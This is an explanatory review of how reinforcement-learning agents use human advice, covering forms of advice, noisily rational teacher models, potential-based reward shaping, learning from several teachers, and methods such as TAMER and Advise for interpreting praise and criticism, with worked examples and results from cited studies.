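# How learning agents use a teacher's advice when the teacher's goals are uncertain or shared

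## What counts as advice, and what can the agent be unsure about?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot or a program that plays a game) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) note that exploration can be very slow in complex problems and can put the agent in danger, and that designers find it hard to write a reward that anticipates every aspect of a task. A human teacher can help by telling the agent what to do, what to avoid or how well it has just done. To use this help, the agent needs some assumption about what the teacher wants, knows and means by each signal. Methods for learning from advice differ mainly in these assumptions.

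### The basic terms

At each moment the agent is in a *state*, which describes the current situation, and picks an *action*. The action leads to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. The *reward function*, R(s, a), gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and so defines the goal. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

Many actions matter mainly for what they make possible later, so the agent judges a policy by the total reward it collects over time. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on:

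Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here the value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onwards.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid where the goal square gives a reward of +1, lava pits give −200 and plain squares give nothing. Suppose the agent stands three moves from the goal, with a pit beside it, and γ is 0.9. If it plays perfectly afterwards, a step towards the goal has an action value of 0.9², or 0.81, because the reward comes two steps later. A step away from the goal means five moves in all, so its action value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A step into the pit has an action value of −200 if the run ends there.

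*Regret* is how much less reward the agent earns than a stated comparison policy would. Compared with the best policy, an agent that wastes its first step and then plays perfectly has a regret of about 0.15, and an agent that walks straight into the lava has a regret of about 201. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead compares a robot's reward with what it would have earned by carrying out every human order literally. When the human makes mistakes, a robot can earn more than that and still earn much less than the best policy would.

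### From the Advice Taker to reinforcement learning

The idea of a machine that takes advice dates from the early years of artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, John McCarthy proposed a program called the Advice Taker. A person would improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it" about its surroundings and the result the person wanted. McCarthy held that a program can learn only what it could also be told. He also noticed that people instruct machines mostly with commands, but instruct one another mostly by describing the situation and adding a few commands. The program could deduce the consequences of such descriptions by combining them with the information it already had, so the instructor would need to know less about its inner state. An MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky paired the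 project with a new programming language for symbolic expressions, later known as Lisp, in which they meant to write the program.

Working systems came much later. Najar and Chetouani trace the first one to Hayes-Roth and colleagues, who in 1981 described a card-playing agent that took its concepts, rules and rules of thumb from a human in the form of Lisp expressions. The same group set out a general scheme for taking advice, which later writers summarise in five steps:

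1. Request or receive the advice.
2. Represent it in an internal form.
3. Make it usable, a step known as operationalization.
4. Integrate it with what the agent already knows.
5. Judge its value.

The third step is needed because an agent can understand advice and still be unable to follow it. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, gives an example from the card game Hearts: never lead a suit in which an opponent has no cards left. Players can't see their opponents' hands, so they first have to turn this advice into something they can carry out, for instance by counting how many cards of the suit have already appeared. Integration is also risky because new advice may repeat or contradict what the agent already holds, as the Cardiff University lecture notes *Automated Advice Taking* mention.

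*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) brought the scheme into reinforcement learning. The teacher wrote if-then rules and loops, the system built them into the neural network that estimated Q, and further trial and error refined them. Advice that earned little reward would lose its influence, so this training did much of the fifth step. This works only if the agent has its own reward to check the advice against.

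### The forms of advice

Najar and Chetouani define advice as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. They divide it by whether it depends on context. *General advice* is self-contained, and the teacher can give all of it before learning starts. *Contextual advice* depends on the state in which the teacher gives it, so the agent has to use that state to interpret it. Contextual advice is *guidance* if it concerns a future action and *feedback* if it concerns a past one. Feedback is *evaluative* if it only judges the action and *corrective* if it also gives the right one.

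| Form of advice | When it applies | Example on the lava grid |
|---|---|---|
| General constraint | Throughout the task | "Lava does damage." |
| General instruction | Whenever its condition holds | "If there is lava on your right, go down." |
| Guidance | Before an action | "Try up or down." |
| Contextual instruction (guidance that names one action) | Before an action | "Go down." |
| Evaluative feedback | After an action | "Wrong." |
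| Corrective feedback | After an action | "You should have gone down." |

These forms divide the work differently between teacher and agent. "Wrong" is easy to say and easy to program, but it rules out only one action, and the agent must find the right one by trial. A correction removes that search, though a designer must first encode which signal stands for which action. With general rules, the teacher doesn't have to watch every step, but writing a good rule takes knowledge of the task, the surroundings and the robot's sensors. The teacher can give a contextual instruction such as "go down" without that foresight, but the agent must then guess which features of the state made the instruction right, and so where else it applies.

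Evaluative feedback also includes rankings, in which the teacher watches two runs and picks the better one. The robotics survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also classes preferences as evaluative feedback. Developers train large language models on this kind of feedback by asking people which of two answers is better.

Some authors use "advice" only for suggested actions, while others use it for any outside input that the agent could use in its decisions. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), the adviser assigns a value to a state rather than recommending an action, for example by saying that a square with a hole in it is "likely not beneficial". The adviser can also indicate how unsure they are.

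### Where advice shades into demonstration

Najar and Chetouani classify teaching as demonstration if the teacher performs the task and as advice if the teacher only communicates. They concede that the distinction is not always clear. A person who steers a robot with a joystick produces a demonstration, but the joystick commands could equally be described as a continuous stream of contextual instructions. Demonstration and advice still differ in control, because the robot has to execute the joystick commands, whereas an agent told to "turn left" may still go right. An agent can therefore weigh advice before acting on it, and much of the theory of advice-taking concerns how it should do so.

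Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between advice and demonstration. A few early papers counted demonstrations as advice. Physical corrections are also hard to classify, because a person who pushes a robot's arm off its path is partly performing the task and partly commenting on it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds a more unusual case, in which the person moves objects in the scene instead of touching the robot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes demonstrations and other feedback in one mathematical framework, as choices the teacher made from a set of options. Under that framework, the distinction matters little for an agent trying to infer a goal. It matters more for safety and for the teacher's workload, because a demonstrator must be able to do the task and must attend to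 it throughout.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Imagine that the agent on the lava grid steps onto a plain white square and the teacher says "wrong". At least four explanations fit.

- **How the world works.** The square may be slippery and tip the agent into the lava on its next move.
- **What the goal is.** The teacher may want the agent to stay off that square for a reason that the agent's reward function leaves out.
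- **What the signal means.** "Wrong" may refer to an earlier step, or it may mean only that a better move existed.
- **How reliable the teacher is.** The teacher may have misjudged the position or pressed the wrong button.

Each explanation calls for a different response, and the agent cannot tell from a single signal which one applies. Designers therefore decide some of these questions in advance and leave the agent to learn the rest. Abel and colleagues focus on ignorance of the world and of the reward, either of which can lead to disaster, and assume that the human is trying in good faith to help. Other work examines what the signal means. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts methods that treat praise as a reward to maximise with methods that treat it as information about which action is right, and cites evidence that people's feedback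 shifts with the agent's current policy. A trainer's reliability can be represented by a single number. The Advise algorithm, as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, uses a consistency level, which is the probability that a trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct.

### Whether teacher and agent want the same thing

The form that uncertainty about the goal takes depends on how the teacher's goal relates to the agent's. In Abel and colleagues' framework, the goal is shared and known. The agent observes the reward it gets from the environment, and the teacher helps it collect more. If the teacher's advice is poor, the agent can in principle find out from the rewards.

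Milli and colleagues study an assistance game, a model in which two players share a reward function that only one of them knows. Here the human knows it, and the robot learns about it from the human's orders, some of which may be mistakes. Advice therefore does more than speed up learning, because it gives the robot evidence of what it should be trying to achieve.

Sometimes the two parties do not share a goal at all. In *The Economics of Advice*, Ottaviani (2000) models a financial adviser who knows more than the investor, and asks what would give the adviser a reason to tell the truth. A careless adviser and a self-interested one can offer the same bad tip. Asking several times may help if the adviser is careless, since independent errors tend to cancel out, but a self-interested adviser is likely to repeat the same tip.

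### The noisily rational teacher

When the goal is shared but the teacher makes mistakes, the agent needs a model of those mistakes. The most common one is the *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, teacher, who picks better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get a probability one divides each action's exp(βQ) by the sum over all the available actions. The *rationality parameter* β sets how closely the teacher's choices follow the action values. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows the teacher approaches perfect choice. With only two actions the formula reduces to

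P(a₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q₁ − Q₂)))

so that only the difference in action value counts. On the lava grid, a step towards the goal was worth 0.81 and a step away about 0.66. A teacher with β = 1 recommends the better of these two steps only 54% of the time. With β = 10 the figure is 82%, and with β = 30 it is 99%. Yet if the alternative is a step into the lava, even the teacher with β = 1 practically never recommends it, because the difference is now about 201. The model thus places errors where they cost little. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe such a human as one who occasionally goes wrong in "unimportant" situations. It also follows that a value of β means nothing without the scale of the rewards: multiply every reward by ten, and β = 1 produces the behaviour that β = 10 did before.

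An agent can use the model in reverse to infer the goal from the teacher's advice. For example, an agent might know only that the goal is three moves to the left or three moves to the right, with even odds. If the teacher says "right" and the agent assumes β = 10, its confidence that the goal is on the right rises to 82%. If the teacher slipped and the goal is on the left, the agent now gives the true goal only an 18% chance. It would have given it 1% with β = 30 and 46% with β = 1. A teacher's mistake therefore misleads the agent more when the agent overrates the teacher. In simulations from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β too high likewise damaged the inferred reward more than setting it too low.

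Papers use β in opposite ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) multiplies Q by β, as above. Milli and colleagues divide Q by β, as do Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, so in their work β = 0 means perfect rationality and a large β means random choice. The β = 2 in Milli and colleagues' experiments corresponds to 0.5 in the multiplying form. The parameter's name doesn't reliably show which form a paper uses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) multiplies by β but calls it a "temperature parameter", a name usually given to a quantity one divides by.

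A more serious problem is that people also err in consistent directions, while β describes only scatter around the right answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe the Linda problem, in which most people judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. By default, their simulated training data favour the biased answer three times out of four. Under the two-option formula, β times the difference in reward is then about 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. No positive β reverses the sign, and more data of the same kind only makes the agent more certain that the biased answer is better. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if the model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, an agent cannot use it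 to recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β, which they lower when a language model judges that the preference probably reflects a bias. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often. But the method needs knowledge from outside the advice. On the larger of their two datasets, the language model was sometimes wrong about the direction of a bias, and the researchers corrected it with twenty labelled examples of each kind.

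## How does advice help an agent that already has a reward to pursue?

In the oldest setting for advice in reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a reward. The agent could in principle learn the task alone, so advice only shortens the search.

This setting implicitly assumes that the teacher wants what the reward measures. Suppose the teacher tells a delivery robot to keep off the grass, but the designer left grass out of the reward function. A robot that checks advice against reward will eventually try crossing the grass, find that the shortcut earns more reward, and stop following the advice. It cannot tell a mistaken teacher from one who cares about something the designer forgot.

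### Writing advice into a network

Maclin and Shavlik gave their advice to a Q-learning agent. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates come from a neural network whose inputs describe what the agent senses and whose outputs give one value per action. Each hidden unit combines several inputs into an intermediate signal.

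The teacher watches the agent play and types an instruction whenever one seems useful. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a university lecture on the method (Nandivada, 2000), gives an example: if an enemy is nearby to the west and an obstacle is nearby to the north, move east and then north. The instruction enters the network in five steps.

1. A compiler translates terms such as "near" and "west" into conditions on the sensor inputs.
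2. The system adds a hidden unit that switches on when both conditions hold.
3. It connects this unit to the output for "move east", which raises the estimated value of that action whenever the unit is on.
4. For the second move it adds another unit, which switches on if the first was on a moment ago and the agent has just moved east. This unit raises the value of "move north".
5. Q-learning resumes and adjusts the new connections along with the old ones.

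Loops also rely on units that carry information from one moment to the next. Later advice can use terms that earlier advice defined. Bad advice loses its influence in the fifth step.

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, tested an early version in a game on a 7 × 7 grid, where the agent collects rewards and flees from enemies. An episode ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps. Advised agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one set of advice and trained for 2,000 more, while the unadvised agents trained for all 3,000. Nandivada reproduces the averages:

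| Advice | Total reward | Enemies eliminated | Reward items collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Advice on eliminating enemies produced the most eliminations, and advice on being surrounded produced the longest survival, so the agents probably used the advice. Its timing mattered little, since agents that got it after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes ended up with about the same reward. The 1996 paper also reports that a second round of advice can bring further gains.

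In *Paper Review #5*, a student review of the 1994 paper, Gustafson (2000) objects that extra hidden units might increase the training needed. Both groups had 3,000 episodes, so the table shows that advised agents did better with the same amount of practice, but not how much practice the advice saved.

### When a bonus backfires

A teacher can also give the agent extra reward for promising behaviour, without changing its network. This is called *reward shaping*. It works with almost any learning method, but a badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

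In a lecture, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that has to travel along a row of four positions to a goal. Each move along the row earns −1, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so the direct route earns 97. To speed up learning, the teacher adds a bonus of 3 for every move along the row in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. The bicycle can therefore always earn more by making another round trip before it heads for the goal.

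Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Bonuses that cancel out

The cure is to charge for moving away as much as the agent earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

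F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The smallest loop goes from state A to state B and back. Suppose γ = 1, A has potential 0 and B has potential 3. Going from A to B earns a bonus of 3 − 0 = 3, and going back earns 0 − 3 = −3. The bonuses cancel, so the bicycle's total reward for the two moves is −2, as it was without them. The factor γ makes the bonuses cancel even when later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the move to B earns 2.7 and the move back earns −3, which counts as −2.7 because it comes a step later.

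The same cancellation works along any path. For an agent that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing. The bonuses therefore change every action value in a state by the same amount:

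Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ is the action value with the bonus included. Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the actions keep the same ranking and the best policy stays the same. The equation holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. With γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually ends the run and that the end state has a potential of 0.

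*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who doesn't know how the environment works therefore can't be sure that any other kind of bonus is safe.

A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. On a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used −(distance to the goal)/0.8 as the potential. If the potential matched the best attainable values exactly, every state would have a shaped value of 0 under the best policy, and the agent would have little left to learn.

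Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner that receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate of Q(s, a). The teacher's hint is thus a first guess that experience corrects. A wrong guess can slow learning a lot, but it doesn't change the policy that the agent is learning towards.

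### Advice about actions

A potential over states can express "being near the door is good" but not "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan closed this gap in 2003 by letting the potential depend on the action as well. In their *look-ahead advice*, the bonus is

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent's current policy picks in the next state. The potentials cancel along a path as before, but what remains now differs between actions: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it chooses an action.

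On the lava grid from the previous section, a step towards the goal had an action value of 0.81 and a step away about 0.66. Suppose the teacher recommends the step towards the goal with a potential of 0.5, and all other potentials are 0. The learned values approach 0.31 and 0.66, so an agent that chose actions by these values alone would eventually step away from the goal, against the good advice. Adding the potential back to the learned values restores 0.81 and 0.66.

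If the teacher recommends the step away from the goal instead, the agent tries that first, because all its learned values start at 0 and only the potential differs between the two steps. The learned values later settle at 0.81 for the step towards the goal and 0.16 for the step away. Adding the potential of 0.5 raises the step away to only 0.66, so the agent then steps towards the goal.

### Advice from an unsure teacher

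Potentials express how good the teacher thinks a state or action is, but not how sure the teacher is. Dagenais and David measured the effect of the teacher's uncertainty in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*. Their agent crosses a frozen lake of 12 × 12 squares, a fifth of which are holes. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, which earns a reward of 1, or falls into a hole, which earns nothing.

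Before the agent starts, an adviser rates some of the squares from −2 to +2. The system splits each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and blends the result into the agent's initial policy. After that, the agent learns from reward alone. Suppose an agent next to the goal would choose each of its four moves 25% of the time without advice. By the system's formulas, a rating of +2 for the goal raises the chance of stepping there to 57% if the uncertainty is 0, and to 35% if it is 0.5.

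The researchers compared two kinds of adviser. One was a program that rated either every square or just the holes and the goal. The other was one of the authors, who knew the map and rated 10% or 5% of the squares. Each agent played 10,000 episodes, so its highest possible total was 10,000. The unadvised agent averaged 698 over 30 repetitions, although the researchers had tuned the learning settings in its favour. The advised agents averaged:

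| Uncertainty | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal (20%) | Human, 10% | Human, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

When the adviser was certain, rating about seven squares (5% of them) raised the total from 698 to 8,051. Up to an uncertainty of 0.4, every kind of advice was statistically significantly better than no advice. From 0.6 upwards none was, although most of the averages were still higher, which suggests that results varied widely between repetitions. Rating 10% of the squares was significantly better than rating 5% only up to an uncertainty of 0.4. Dagenais and David conclude that unsure advisers should give less advice, but their data show only that the extra advice had no detectable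 benefit at higher uncertainty.

The study tested vague advice but not false advice. Both advisers knew the whole map, and the researchers set the uncertainty by hand. False advice could do more harm, because under the same formulas a rating of −2 with no uncertainty cuts the chance of stepping onto a square to zero. An agent that never goes there cannot find out that the warning was wrong.

### Several teachers, some of them bad

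Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor designed the method in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) to allow for bad teachers. The student asks all its teachers what to do in each new state and stores the majority's answer, so each teacher needs to answer only once per state. If three teachers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but voting can't correct an error that most of the teachers share.

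The student follows the stored advice for a share w of the time and its own policy for the rest, and it lowers w as it learns. (Zhan and colleagues write β for this share, a letter that stands for the teacher's rationality elsewhere in the report.) To measure the quality of the advice, they divide the regret of always following the teachers by the regret of the student's learning method on its own. With ρ for this ratio, the upper limit they derive for the student's regret is the limit for learning alone multiplied by

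1 − w + ρw

A perfect teacher has ρ = 0. If w is 0.5, a teacher with ρ = 0.2 lowers the factor to 0.6, and a teacher with ρ = 3 raises it to 2. When ρ exceeds 1, the advice does more harm than good, which researchers call *negative transfer*.

Even good teachers can reach that point, because ρ also depends on the student. Suppose a teacher loses 0.1 per step compared with the best policy, while a student learning alone has a total regret of 5√T after T steps. After 100 steps the teacher's regret is 10 and the student's is 50, so ρ is 0.2. After 10,000 steps the figures are 1,000 and 500, and ρ has risen to 2 because the student's mistakes have become smaller while the teacher's have not. An agent that keeps following an imperfect teacher for a fixed share of its moves therefore loses reward indefinitely.

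The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It uses the smallest w of the whole training period, and in the experiments w halved in each of ten rounds, down to about 0.001. Even with perfect teachers, the guaranteed improvement is then only about 0.1%. Zhan and colleagues measured much larger effects when they tested groups of ten teachers on a combination lock, a grid of four rooms and a puzzle game called Block Dude. With perfect teachers, the student matched the best policy from the beginning. With teachers who advised at random or always recommended the worst action, it did worse than a student without advice, but eventually reached optimal behaviour.

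### Which agents can outgrow their teacher

Zhan and colleagues compared their student with an earlier method by Azar and others, which picks the best policy from those the teachers offer. That method can never do better than its best teacher, and it showed no learning when the teachers were very poor. To do better than its teachers, an agent needs a policy of its own, and the advice must influence it less as it gains experience. Maclin and Shavlik's agent does this by retraining the connections that hold the advice, potential-based bonuses act as a first guess that later estimates replace, and Zhan and colleagues' student consults its teachers less and less. A plain bonus for advised behaviour never fades, however, so with more experience the agent only gets better at collecting the bonus.

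*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes further ways to recover from bad advice. One earlier system learns values that offset the advice, and another penalizes the agent for ignoring advice but reduces the penalty over time. In the paper's own method, new advice can overwrite old advice that it contradicts. This can fix an error quickly, but only if the teacher notices the error.

An agent that uses its own reward to detect bad advice must sometimes do what the teacher advised against. This is acceptable in the setting that Zhan and colleagues assume, where no mistake permanently lowers the reward the agent can still earn. On the lava grid, an agent that tests a correct warning about a pit loses 200 in reward.

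## How can an agent work out what praise and criticism mean?

An agent with its own reward can compare advice with results. But often nobody has written a reward for the task, so the agent can learn only from "good" and "bad". Suppose an owner wants her dog Fido to walk along a garden path to the house, and she says "good" after one of his steps. Fido could interpret the word in at least four ways, each with its own learning method.

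| What "good" means | Method | What the agent does | What it assumes about the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward to collect | Q-learning | Seeks the most praise over time | The desired behaviour earns the most praise in total |
| A rating of the action | TAMER | Predicts each action's rating and takes the highest | The teacher has already considered later consequences |
| Evidence that the action is right | Policy shaping | Weighs the labels for and against each action | The teacher knows the right action and errs at a known rate |
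| An improvement on current behaviour | COACH | Makes the action more likely | The teacher compares the action with what the agent usually does |

### Praise as a reward

The simplest method is to count each "good" as a reward of 1 and run Q-learning. Fido then earns 1 for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back, and the run ends when he goes in. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going in from one step away earns 1. Stepping back and forth for ever earns

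γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²) ≈ 4.7

so Fido never enters the house. This is the same kind of loop that trapped the bicycle in the previous section. The owner could close it by scolding him for each step back, but the penalty would have to exceed 0.71. A penalty of 0.5 still leaves the loop worth 2.1.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), the source of the Fido example, tested whether people avoid such loops. Online participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, with a path leading to a house and a garden to keep out of. They responded to every possible step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). They also said which sequences of rewards and punishments they thought a dog would like, so the researchers could identify loops that were rewarding overall by the participants' own judgement.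 Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one. A six-step loop along part of the path and back through the garden gave the dog an average total reward of 1.20.

In a follow-up, each participant trained one dog that gradually mastered the task. After two perfect days, the dog still earned 0.67 for the same tour. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though people still rewarded the individual steps along the path. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment mainly to communicate which actions are right. Not all of their data fit this conclusion. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, but 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, and so praised it for walking along the path in the wrong direction. An agent that took this praise as a sign of the right action would also be misled.

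In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) call these loops "positive circuits" and attribute them to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward. One remedy is to lower γ so that the agent gives less weight to later rewards. If γ is 0, Fido compares only the next rewards, 1 for going in and 0 for stepping back, and goes in. In this example, going in is the better choice whenever γ is below about 0.62. Earlier researchers who trained agents on human reward had mostly used γ values between 0.7 and 0.9, lower than is usual in reinforcement learning, apparently without noticing the pattern.

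The other remedy is to let the task continue after the goal. If the owner returns Fido to the start of the path each time Fido enters the house, walking the path repeatedly earns 1 per step, or 10 in total with γ at 0.9, compared with 4.7 for the loop. In several user studies, far-sighted agents learned well in continuing tasks. But when the agent updated its estimates mostly for states near its current position, generally positive reward caused problems in continuing tasks too.

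### Praise as a rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the short-sighted reading into a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They reasoned that a teacher who watches an action can already judge its long-term effects, so the agent needn't add up future praise. It only has to predict the teacher's response, Ĥ(s, a), to action a in state s. Learning then takes four steps:

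1. The agent acts, and the teacher gives a positive or negative number h.
2. If the teacher gives no feedback, the agent leaves its predictions alone.
3. Otherwise it shifts Ĥ(s, a) towards h.
4. In the next state, it takes the action with the highest prediction.

Criticism lowers the prediction for a bad action until another one ranks higher, so the agent doesn't need to try actions at random. Delay is a bigger problem, because people take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and a fast agent has already taken another action by then. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent actions according to how likely each was to have prompted it. If an agent acts every 0.15 seconds and the teacher's delay is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the latest action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

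Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. A standard reinforcement learner that Knox and Stone tuned themselves reached about 30 after hundreds of games. The best policy-search methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. In a second task, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned learner for the first five episodes and about equally well afterwards. Human ratings thus gave the agents a fast start, but the trainers' skill limited how much the agents could improve. Most Tetris trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

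TAMER also relies on the teacher to rate the same action the same way each time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) constructed a case where this fails. They trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession that added up to a large total. Then they trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. The robot then drove off because the reward was far smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the praise lowered the rating for staying still below the rating for driving.

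### Praise as evidence

With policy shaping, the size of a reward doesn't matter. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, the algorithm mentioned in the first section. Advise uses the "right" and "wrong" labels and the teacher's consistency, C, to calculate how likely each action is to be right.

Suppose an action has received p positive and n negative labels. If the action is right, the probability of these labels is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the two factors change places. Starting from even odds and writing d for p − n, Bayes' rule gives

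P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

For C = 0.8 and d = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One more "wrong" label lowers d to 1 and the probability to 0.8. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability is 0.5 for any d.

This formula calculates each action's probability of being right separately. If exactly one of four moves is right, and only one move has labels, with d = 2, then the probability that the labeled move is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 3 × 0.04), or about 0.84, because any of the other three could still be the right one.

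Advise works alongside an agent that also learns from a reward. It multiplies the probability from the labels by the agent's own estimate that the action is best, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If there are two actions and the agent gives the praised one a 30% chance of being best, two positive labels raise that to 87%. If long experience has reduced the agent's estimate to 1%, the same labels raise it only to 14%, so clear experience can outweigh a few mistaken labels.

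Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with reward shaping and with action biasing, which converts feedback to a number and uses it only when choosing actions. The table shows each method's gain over the same learner without feedback during 300 episodes, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, moderate feedback | Frogger, moderate feedback |
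|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Perfect feedback means a correct label after every action. Moderate feedback means a label after half of the actions, with 80% of the labels correct. When only 55% of labels were correct, Advise did about as well as or better than the learner without feedback, while the other methods could block learning. Reward shaping also made Pac-Man go back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, only Advise still helped noticeably, because the other methods would have needed retuning for the new size.

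The simulated teacher made the test easier for Advise, however. It was given the right action for every state, its errors were independent, and the researchers gave the algorithm the true value of C, the teacher's consistency. Where several actions were equally good, they added a small penalty to all but one so that only one was right. When they set the algorithm's estimate of C to 0.55 for a teacher whose true C was 0.8, nearly all the benefit disappeared. Setting the estimate to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

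### Praise as a comparison

Real teachers break a more basic assumption, namely that an action is either right or wrong whatever the agent did before. In an online experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing a forbidden area. The dog made three runs. On the third it always took a safe detour, but on the first two it had either cut through the forbidden area, taken the same detour or used the best route. People then rated the first step of the third run on a scale from −50 to 50:

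| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Through the forbidden area | +9.8 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

People who had seen worse behavior praised the detour, while people who hadn't seen it criticized the same step in the same place. Advise would count the praise as evidence that the detour is right, although these teachers meant only that the agent had improved.

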